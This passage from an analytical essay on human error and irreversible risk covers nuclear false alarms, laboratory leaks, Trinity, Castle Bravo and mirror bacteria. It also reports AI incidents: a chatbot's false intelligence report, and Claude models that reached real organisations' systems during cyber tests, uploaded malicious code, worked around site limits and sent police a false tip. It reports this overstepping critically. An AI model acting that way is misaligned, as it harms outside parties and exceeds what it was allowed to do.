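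Two other well-known false alarms began with a machine fault. On 3 June 1980, screens at the American bomber command showed two incoming missiles and then 200. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages that listed zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the satellites and radars showed no missiles. The same thing happened three days later. The false alarms were partly a human error, because the designers had left out a routine check that would have detected the corrupted messages.

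On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had not been sure.

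Human judgement ended all four of these false alarms, though human error had started those of 1979 and 1995. The cases don't show that people catch false alarms reliably, because one that nobody caught might have left no one alive to record it. In 1979 and 1980, the people who caught the error relied on a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty equipment, and they had time to consult it. Petrov had a less complete second source and had to fill the gap with a guess about American strategy. The Russian crews in 1995 could only keep watching the same object until its path became clear.

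### Laboratory accidents

The nuclear alarms stopped before anyone died. Laboratory errors have often gone further, partly because an escaping microbe sets off no alarm.

In early April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later emigrated, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but the supervisor did not copy it into the logbook. The next shift saw no mention of the filter in the log and started the machinery. On this account, a lapse of a few seconds let the laboratory run without the filter that protected the city. Alibek was not there, so his account is second-hand.

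The evidence for the release itself is much stronger. In a 1994 paper in Science, Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip, no more than about four kilometres long, downwind of the laboratory. At least 66 people died. Nobody inside the laboratory stopped the release in time, and doctors learned of it when patients began to arrive. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992. The death toll stayed in the dozens because little material escaped and because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, neither of which was a result of the staff's care that day. If the laboratory had been drying a contagious agent, the same missing line in a logbook could have started an epidemic.

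In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared in cattle on a farm near the Pirbright site in southern England, where a government-funded animal disease institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. HSE's investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains, and that construction vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. A separate scientific review found that people at the site had worried about the drains for years, but that the organisations involved had not agreed to pay for new ones. The drains were therefore a latent condition known to the people responsible. Leaving them in place was a mistake if those people thought the drains would hold, but closer to a coordination failure if each organisation understood the danger and waited for another to pay.

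No one caught the error until the virus had escaped and a farmer's animals fell sick. The government banned livestock movements nationwide almost at once. Officials confirmed the disease at two farms in August, then at six more in September, after they had thought the outbreak was over. The official review by Iain Anderson put the cost at about £47 million to the government and roughly £100 million to the farming industry. In the British outbreak of 2001, which had a different origin and spread unnoticed for weeks, farmers and officials slaughtered more than six million animals.

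Three American cases came to light within a few weeks in 2014. In one, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta used an unsuitable procedure to kill anthrax bacteria and sent the samples to colleagues who worked without full protection. The staff had checked for surviving bacteria after only one day and found none. About a week later, they noticed growth on plates that they would normally have destroyed by then but had kept because of trouble with a steriliser door. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, and many took antibiotics, but none fell ill.

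Another CDC laboratory contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to the Department of Agriculture, whose researchers discovered the error when their chickens died. The CDC's inquiry found that the scientist had probably hurried, finishing in 51 minutes a job that should have taken at least 90. Staff then took about six weeks to tell the agency's leaders. In July, workers clearing a storage room on a government campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, although the virus was supposed to exist in only two laboratories in the world. Two of the vials still contained live virus.

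No one died in the 2014 cases, and they caused little harm beyond closed laboratories and lost work. They are still useful evidence for the second premise because they happened at a leading public health agency, among people who handle dangerous microbes for a living. The errors were also ordinary ones, since someone hurried, someone trusted a test that was too short, and nobody looked in a box for sixty years.

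### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military prepared to act on it, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Their account relies on four unnamed people who knew of the episode.

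An analyst at a special operations command had intelligence from the US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The analyst gave a chatbot both classified intercepts and public information, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate.

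Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to two of the four sources in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it, and found that the cargo was not what the report claimed. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship.

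Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii commented on the episode to CNN. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official later told the outlet that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports and remains committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The sources did not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

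The human error was to send on the chatbot's false answer without checking it against the manifest and the intercepts. This was a lapse if the analyst meant to check but forgot, and a mistake in Reason's sense if the analyst thought the chatbot reliable enough. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, nobody outside the military knows which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had misread the evidence. The formatting probably made things worse, because the usual layout made the claim look like a trained analyst's work, whereas an officer who receives a chatbot's answer has some reason to doubt it. The exercise data of 1979 similarly looked like an attack because it appeared on the warning screens.

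One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement. A boarding would have angered China, but a war would have required several further decisions in both Beijing and Washington. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* rightly points out that the public evidence cannot show whether the operation would have led to a clash.

The sources' other claims bear more directly on the second premise. One told CNN that similar false outputs had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence services, and officials said that no single standard exists for checking AI-generated information. Some also said that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said, echoing von Neumann's worry about speed on the scale of a single office. Democratic Representatives Jamie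 Raskin and Robert Garcia have since cited the episode in a letter asking the White House for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

Their letter also cites an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed 123 children. Nobody caught that error in time. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a missed note identifying the building as a school, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. If both accounts are right, the correct information existed in each case, and the difference was whether someone looked at it before the operation.

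### AI tests that reached real organisations

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, partly to learn how dangerous the models would be if misused. The tests are meant to take place in closed environments with invented targets. On 30 July 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests.

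Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its records after its rival OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. The review covered 141,006 test runs, some from as early as April (Defense One, 2026). Six runs were involved, four of which affected the same organisation. One model uploaded a malicious program that ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Horne (2026) in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*.

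Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure illustrates the formula for expected loss. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see events that would probably never happen in a hundred tests. The figure can't be used as an error rate for people or models, because it counts only what the review found, and runs without internet access could not have reached a real organisation.

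Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, according to the company's statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that ran the tests. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. The misunderstanding was the kind of human error that Reason calls a mistake, because people carried out a plan based on a false belief about the equipment.

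The model's behaviour contributed too. Horne quotes Anthropic's concession that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior". A more cautious model might have stopped when it saw signs that a target was real, just as a locksmith with permission to break into a training house should stop if he finds a family inside.

Real companies were harmed only because the network was open and the model did not stop in time, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. Still, in the July cases the human error seems more basic, because it supplied the false statement that the model acted on. Horne reports that Anthropic also contrasted these cases with OpenAI's, where the models had broken out of isolation by exploiting an unknown flaw. Classifying the July cases as human error suits Anthropic, since it makes the fault look easier to fix, but the outside experts in *Anthropic AI Testing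 Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) also thought the main lesson was about how organisations run their tests.

Later findings are harder to attribute to configuration. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes further cases, reported by Anthropic in October 2026, in which models used outside websites, including some government sites, in ways nobody intended. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the incidents it disclosed in July and September. It describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, which is model behaviour more than human error.

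One of the October cases combines the two. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The people who wrote its instructions had forbidden it to log in or share personal details but had not thought to forbid submitting forms. The police department's system flagged the message as spam on 18 July, and it went no further. Anthropic discovered the submission only on 28 September, and the department called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The July cases were small accidents for the three organisations rather than near misses, because no one caught the error while it was happening and the people who made it learned about it months later.

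### Two readings of a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster if a safeguard, a person or chance had not stopped it. People draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. Some see the alarm of 1979 as evidence of how close a trivial error brought the world to nuclear war, while others see it as evidence that the protection worked, since officers checked the sensors and found within minutes that the alarm was false. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces, strongly favours the first view. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more reassured by the years such forces have gone without a catastrophe.

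The absence of disaster so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose there have been ten serious false alarms. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all ten times was about 90 per cent. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it was still about 35 per cent. That outcome is only about two and a half times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, so someone who began with a strong opinion either way has little reason to change it.

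The details of each case are more informative, starting with whether the thing that stopped the error was there for that purpose. In 1979, NORAD's officers had separate sensors and a procedure for checking them, which supports the view that protection worked. The CDC laboratory discovered its live anthrax by chance, because a steriliser door that nobody had designed to catch errors would not open that day.

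The alarms also differed in how many barriers remained between them and a nuclear launch. The 1979 alarm never reached the point where a president had to decide, while the 1995 alarm apparently did. In Petrov's case, the number of remaining barriers is disputed. Many accounts say that he prevented a nuclear war by himself, but Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that a decision to retaliate could never have rested on a single source of information. If that is true, his superiors would have waited for the radars, and his judgement spared them some frightening minutes rather than preventing a war. However, the Russian government has an interest in saying so, and the Soviet leaders of 1983 were unusually afraid of a surprise attack, so they might not have waited.

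Repeated errors are a further clue, because the same kind of error should become rarer if an organisation learns from a near miss. The same chip caused two alarms at NORAD within three days in June 1980, seven months after the exercise data caused the 1979 alarm. That looks bad, although the 1979 and 1980 faults differed and NORAD repaired each of them.

Officials took a closer look at the report on the Chinese ship just before the operation, but we don't know whether every such operation requires that check or one officer happened to be curious. If the check was required, the military's safeguard worked, though later than anyone would like. Otherwise, the crew were lucky, and another such report could go through unchecked.

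The two readings can also both be true. Suppose a warning centre catches 99 out of every 100 dangerous false alarms. Its staff can fairly say the protection works. But over twenty such alarms, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20), which is intolerable if the harm is nuclear war.

### Commercial aviation and very low error rates

Commercial aviation provides the best objection to the second premise. Flying an airliner is difficult and a single error can kill hundreds of people, yet fatal accidents have become extremely rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven among 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7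 million in 2018 to 2022, almost a fortyfold improvement. A critic could ask why laboratories and missile forces can't achieve what airlines have.

Airlines have made accidents rare partly by becoming very good at catching errors before they kill anyone, but pilots still make errors often. When trained observers sat in on ordinary flights as part of a safety programme that began at the University of Texas, they recorded at least one crew error on about four flights in five. Most were small, such as a wrong setting that the other pilot corrected. The airlines' safety record is therefore good evidence for safeguards, but bad evidence against the premise that people keep making errors when the stakes are high.

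The other difficulty is that aviation adopted these safeguards after fatal crashes. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, and the US government then required airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground. In 1977 a Dutch captain on the island of Tenerife began his take-off in fog without clearance and hit another jumbo jet on the runway, killing 583 people. Authorities afterwards standardised the words that controllers and pilots use for take-off. The next year a crew near Portland, Oregon, became so absorbed in a landing-gear problem that their aircraft ran out of fuel, and ten people died. American airlines then began to train junior crew members to challenge a captain, and captains to listen.

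Each of these rules, like many others, came from a crash. The industry could learn this way because it survived each crash and could investigate it, and because tens of millions of flights a year quickly show whether a change has helped. Missile warning crews may face only a handful of serious false alarms in a decade, far too few to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in several million.

The critic can fairly reply that aviation also learns from events in which nobody dies. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, the US space agency, and doing so usually gives them some protection from penalties. Laboratories and AI companies could copy that, and Anthropic's review of its old test runs is a similar step. Such reports can reveal a weakness before anyone dies, if people notice the error, feel safe reporting it, and have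 an organisation that acts on the report. The CDC's influenza staff, for example, noticed their error but kept it from their leaders for six weeks.

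## Mistakes that allow no second attempt

Airlines could write safety rules after crashes because the industry survived each one. The third premise of the argument from error is that some mistakes leave nobody able to write rules afterward.

To learn from a mistake, a society needs survivors, a visible cause and enough time to change its behavior. The survivors don't have to be the people who made the mistake. The Dutch captain in the 1977 Tenerife runway collision died, but other pilots and controllers changed the way they spoke over the radio.

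Thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began to sell in 1957, caused harm that was unusually easy to trace. It gave babies malformed limbs, a defect otherwise so rare that doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to the drug in 1961, after about 10,000 children had been harmed. If the drug had instead made heart disease slightly more common thirty years after exposure, doctors might never have noticed the connection.

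People can know the cause of a disaster and still act too late to prevent it. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but some of these gases stay in the air for about a century, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. The world could wait that long because the damage was slow and partial. If the gases had been several times as destructive, the same agreement in 1987 might have come too late.

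### Two versions of the claim

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. People's attitudes to risk come from repeated experience of disasters such as earthquakes, plagues and wars. Bostrom argues that these attitudes fail for existential catastrophes, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee such a disaster and pay to prevent it without having seen one.

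By definition, nobody can undo a permanent loss. Evidence must still show that some real technology could cause one, and that smaller accidents would not teach people enough beforehand.

Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer who has campaigned for decades against reliance on nuclear weapons, wrote in Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012) that for 99.9 per cent of human existence, people could wait for direct evidence of an error before correcting it. The results were sometimes horrendous, but they never threatened the species. He thinks this long success makes it hard for people to see that the method is now obsolete.

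Hellman's main example is nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back from attacking because it fears retaliation. His claim is easier to defend than one about extinction, because a war can leave many survivors and still be fatal to their societies by destroying the governments, laboratories and industries that would have applied the lesson. Bostrom left open whether an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, and thought that a war between India and Pakistan would not end humanity's prospects.

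### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures higher than any in the Earth's history. He wondered whether the heat could make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse and release enough energy to make nearby nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere or ocean had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior about the concern and ordered calculations.

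That superior, Arthur Compton, later told the novelist Pearl Buck how he had reacted. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

Such a fire spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The region cools because its hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists concluded that the losses always exceed the gains. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger, for example that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than experiments with lighter particles suggested.

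Even so, at extreme temperatures the calculated losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching those temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any the scientists were considering, and in such a large volume of hot air, another process would have carried off more energy. The report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. It dates from a year after the first explosion, and historians don't know how closely its calculations match the wartime ones.

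The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The air did not ignite, although the *Foreword* (2021) to a collection of papers on Manhattan Project science notes that the bomb's yield was higher than many of its designers expected. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the sea would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains.

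Trinity therefore never had any real chance of ending the world. Bostrom nevertheless calls it the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide by what they know at the time, and in 1945 they had some reason for doubt. Trinity supports the premise for a narrower reason, which is that the scientists had no safe way to test their full calculation. They could measure in a laboratory how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but they could not explode a bomb in a small, separate atmosphere first. If the calculation had been wrong, the test that revealed the error would have killed everyone who could correct it.

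### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the safety of particle colliders, describes scientists trapped in their bunkers and ships in trouble outside the calculated danger zone. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died that September.

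The usual explanation concerns the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When neutrons strike lithium-6, they produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but in the explosion it also produced tritium and so added far more energy than they had allowed for. Bostrom and *The Black Hole Case* both give this account.

The explanation that lithium-7 greatly increased the bomb's yield is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024) call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and their modern calculations indicate that lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Outsiders cannot check programs that simulate nuclear weapons, but agreement between two separate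 laboratories is better evidence than a story repeated for decades.

The old explanation was easy to believe because lithium-7 was poorly understood. A paper published on the day of the test put one route by which lithium-7 makes tritium at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole process, and by July the laboratory had raised its estimate more than sixfold. But in March 1953 the chemist Willard Libby had already told a government committee, with von Neumann present, that lithium-7 also makes tritium, and had urged his colleagues to measure the reaction before they spent $150 million on a plant to produce lithium-6.

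Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that it "may never be fully understood". But people survived Bravo and had time to learn from it. Even without knowing the cause, its designers could avoid the worst of the harm next time by keeping people further away. On 27 March they exploded another bomb, Castle Romeo, which yielded 11 megatons against an original prediction of 4.

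Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the Bravo calculation rather than the Trinity one. He imagines a world he calls "Castle Bravissimo", where all life on Earth ends in 1945 because a bomb can ignite the air and this fact is as easy to overlook as the error at Bravo.

The comparison is fair up to a point. The Bravo team needed an accurate yield, so an error in either direction would have spoiled their prediction. The ignition team needed only to show that energy losses exceed gains, and could assume the worst for every uncertain number. Such a calculation can still be right despite several errors that would ruin a forecast, but not if it omits a whole process. Any estimate of the risk has to allow for such hidden flaws.

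### Where mistake ends and coordination failure begins

Bostrom calls cases like Castle Bravissimo Type-0 vulnerabilities. In these cases, a technology carries a hidden risk so serious that whoever discovers it will, by default, inadvertently devastate civilisation. "Inadvertently" here excludes devastation caused by coordination failures.

He then imagines a different case, in which careful work had shown a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and the oceans, and settling the question would take ten more years. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had its own bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk.

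A rough calculation shows why they might have gone ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 23 million expected deaths, fewer than the war caused. A leader who counted only living people, and who thought a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would kill more than that, could have chosen to test the weapon without getting any fact wrong. Counting the people who would have been born later makes the gamble look far worse.

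Suppose the test goes ahead and the air ignites. The disaster is a mistake if the physicists believed the chance of ignition was zero. It is also a mistake if they knew the chance was 1 per cent but wrongly thought the bomb was worth the risk, and would have tested it even with a reliable promise that Germany would wait. But if they would have waited provided Germany was bound to wait too, the disaster is a coordination failure. To prevent it, they needed a treaty and a way to check that Germany was keeping it.

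People in that position may also keep taking the risk after the reason for it is gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity, and most of the scientists kept working.

The 1 per cent version is partly a coordination failure, so Bostrom offers a purer example of a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a physics experiment unexpectedly creates strangelets. These are a hypothetical form of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists regard the chance of such an accident as negligible. *The Black Hole Case* asks whether the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could be as flawed as the work at Los Alamos.

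Unlike the first atomic bomb, colliders have a natural precedent. Bostrom notes that cosmic rays collide with far more concentrated energy than the accelerators of 2002 could produce, and those collisions have not destroyed the Earth. The comparison is imperfect, since an accelerator might bring together conditions that cosmic rays do not, but it is much better than having no precedent.

### Mirror-image bacteria

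Biologists have recently faced a case with no natural precedent. Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Proteins in living things are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains only right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make small mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell built from such parts.

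In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply undetected in people, animals and plants. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it. If it spread through soil and water, people would have no obvious way to remove it.

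The group included researchers who had hoped to make mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work on them. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked laboratories not to try to make one and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror-image molecules, some of which may become long-lasting medicines.

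Some critics doubted that a mirror cell could survive outside a laboratory, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it to eat. The scientists had already pointed out that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide would need no food from other organisms. Neither side can safely test this by releasing a mirror cell.

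Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that a mirror organism was still a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back valuable work on molecules. At meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, scientists discussed which research to restrict. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would make mirror-image medicines much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

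No laboratory has announced a mirror bacterium as of 2026, and the timetable in the 2024 warning puts one still years away. Restraint depends mainly on the voluntary choices of scientists and funders. It is fairly easy for now because nobody is close to success and mirror molecules could serve most of the same uses more safely. It would be harder if a company or a government came to expect a large advantage from a mirror bacterium, as the United States did from the atomic bomb.

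The evidence that a mirror bacterium would be disastrous is indirect, and the scientists who warned of it acknowledged the uncertainty. They argued for stopping the work anyway because, if they are right, a single escape from a laboratory could be impossible to reverse, whereas stopping needlessly would mean losing or delaying one kind of cell.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Stopping before a trial is possible when there is only one trial to stop. Most dangerous technologies are already in use, and people run the risk again every year. If the chance of disaster in each year is p, and each year's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

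1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within a century is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999^100). At 1 per cent a year, it is about 63 per cent.

Hellman applies this arithmetic to nuclear war in Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*. He asked hundreds of people to estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how many years deterrence would last before it failed and destroyed civilisation. Nearly all thought ten years too short and 1,000 too long, which leaves 100 years, or a risk of roughly 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the risk over a decade is almost 10 per cent, and a child born in the United States today has a less than even chance of living a full lifetime without such a war. The estimate is based on people's intuitions, so it is weak evidence of the true risk, but it shows what those intuitions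 imply over a lifetime.

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade. The yearly risks then add up to about 10 per cent in the first decade, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total can never pass 20. Compounding the risks instead of adding them gives a chance of about 82 per cent that the disaster never happens, however long the society lasts.

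In the long run, whether a society's risk keeps falling matters more than where it starts. A society with a steady risk of 0.1 per cent a year starts out ten times as safe as the one whose risk keeps halving, and stays ahead for about two centuries. After that, the society with the halving risk is more likely to have survived. The steady society has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000.

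The risk also has to fall fast enough. If the 1 per cent risk halves every fifty years instead of every ten, the chance of never failing drops from 82 to about 37 per cent. If the risk falls to 0.05 per cent and stays there, disaster is almost certain eventually.

People made aviation safer by learning from crashes. They have to reduce the risk of a fatal planetary-scale mistake without ever having seen one, by learning from theory, small experiments and lesser accidents. The best-known critic of the premise disagrees with it mainly about how much people can learn that way.

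### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea that nobody should try a new technology until someone has proved it harmless. He called this "trial without error" and thought it impossible, because people find out what a thing does largely by using it. He also thought it dangerous, because anyone who counts only the harm from acting overlooks the people who stay ill when a medicine never reaches them.

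Wildavsky distinguished two strategies for dealing with danger, "anticipation" and "resilience". Anticipation means preventing a particular danger, and he accepted it where people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. Where they cannot, he preferred resilience, which means keeping enough wealth, knowledge and variety to recover from whatever happens. A society that spends heavily on preventing hypothetical disasters has less left to deal with one it did not foresee.

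The polio vaccine shows the kind of learning he defended. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, an American company, mistakenly sold batches that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials halted vaccination, tightened the tests and started again. Polio in the United States fell from about 29,000 cases that year to fewer than 100 ten years later. If the government had waited for proof that no batch could go wrong, the disease would have crippled many more children than the bad batches did.

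A critic of the third premise can add that dangers usually start small. Boilers leak before they burst, and a new virus usually makes some people ill before it reaches everyone. An essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, similarly objects that Bostrom is too cautious. It argues that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. If so, there would usually be survivors to learn from it.

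That may well be true, but it gives limited comfort. Most people would much rather learn such a lesson some other way than through a billion deaths, and the survivors might lack the means to apply it.

Wildavsky's case is much stronger where a small trial can produce only a small error. A farmer who tries a new seed in one field can lose only that field's crop. With a bomb that ignites the air or a mirror bacterium that spreads, the harm does not depend on the size of the trial, because the process sustains itself. People also understand these dangers poorly, so under Wildavsky's own rule they should rely on resilience, but resilience fails if the disaster destroys the means of recovery.

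### When warnings come, and when people heed them

Small accidents are more likely to give warning in time if they are much more common than the fatal one. Suppose that a technology causes 100 small accidents for every fatal one, in random order, and that the authorities act only after five small accidents. The chance that the fatal accident comes before the fifth small one is about 5 per cent (1 − (100/101)^5). If there are only two small accidents for every fatal one, the chance is about 87 per cent (1 − (2/3)^5). If the authorities acted after the first small accident, these chances would fall to about 1 and 33 per cent.

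The small accidents also have to share a cause with the large one, or people will repair the wrong thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path to an irreversible disaster into four steps: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers against it, and the loss of any way to recover. It argues that each step needs its own evidence. People can learn a good deal from a minor accident about how failures begin, but they usually learn little about whether a society could rebuild, because minor accidents never test that.

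People can also misread a warning. On several space shuttle flights before Challenger's last, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each shuttle came home safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. On a very cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed completely, Challenger broke up, and its seven astronauts died. Managers had known about the problem that caused the accident and had time to act on it, but they were also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

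Aviation and much of industrial chemistry come close to meeting all the conditions. In chemistry, leaks and small fires are far more common than disasters, and investigators can usually find their causes. Most software also comes close, because a faulty program normally fails often, does little damage each time, and can be repaired by its owner within days. Software meets the conditions less well when one update reaches millions of machines at once, because the first failure may then be the large one, as it was with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

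Nuclear weapons meet the conditions only in part. Bravo was a clear warning about fallout, and people eventually heeded it. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the public outcry with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. That took nine years, during which both superpowers tested larger bombs or kept building up their arsenals. Warnings about accidental war are less clear. False alarms are rare, and governments often keep them secret for years. An officer who learns that a computer chip can cause a false alarm can replace the chip, but he cannot take his country's missiles off alert. His government may be afraid to do so while its rival stays ready to fire.

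In biology, whether people can learn from a mistake and try again depends largely on the organism. Laboratories have had many small accidents with microbes that spread poorly, and each is a chance to improve procedures. Experiments sometimes reveal a danger too. In work published in 2001, Australian scientists who wanted a virus to make mice infertile instead produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not harm people, so the scientists learned without harming anyone that a small genetic change can make a virus far deadlier. But Bostrom points out that they published the result openly, although a similar change might make smallpox worse.

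None of these lessons guarantees that the first accident with a highly contagious virus will be small. Ten harmless anthrax leaks are weak evidence of what one leak of such a virus would do. Mirror bacteria fit the conditions worst, because the first clear sign that they can survive in the wild might be that they are already living there.

AI systems do cause many small accidents, and the incidents of 2026 may prove to be useful warnings. Their value depends on whether a more serious failure would have similar causes, and on whether companies would slow down even if their competitors did not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also describes a path that requires no accident. People hand over one decision after another to AI systems because each transfer is convenient, until they have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Handing over decisions need not lead to this if people keep the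 right to take them back and the skills to manage without AI. If they lost both gradually, there might never be a single event to investigate.

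## Safeguards that do not depend on the operator

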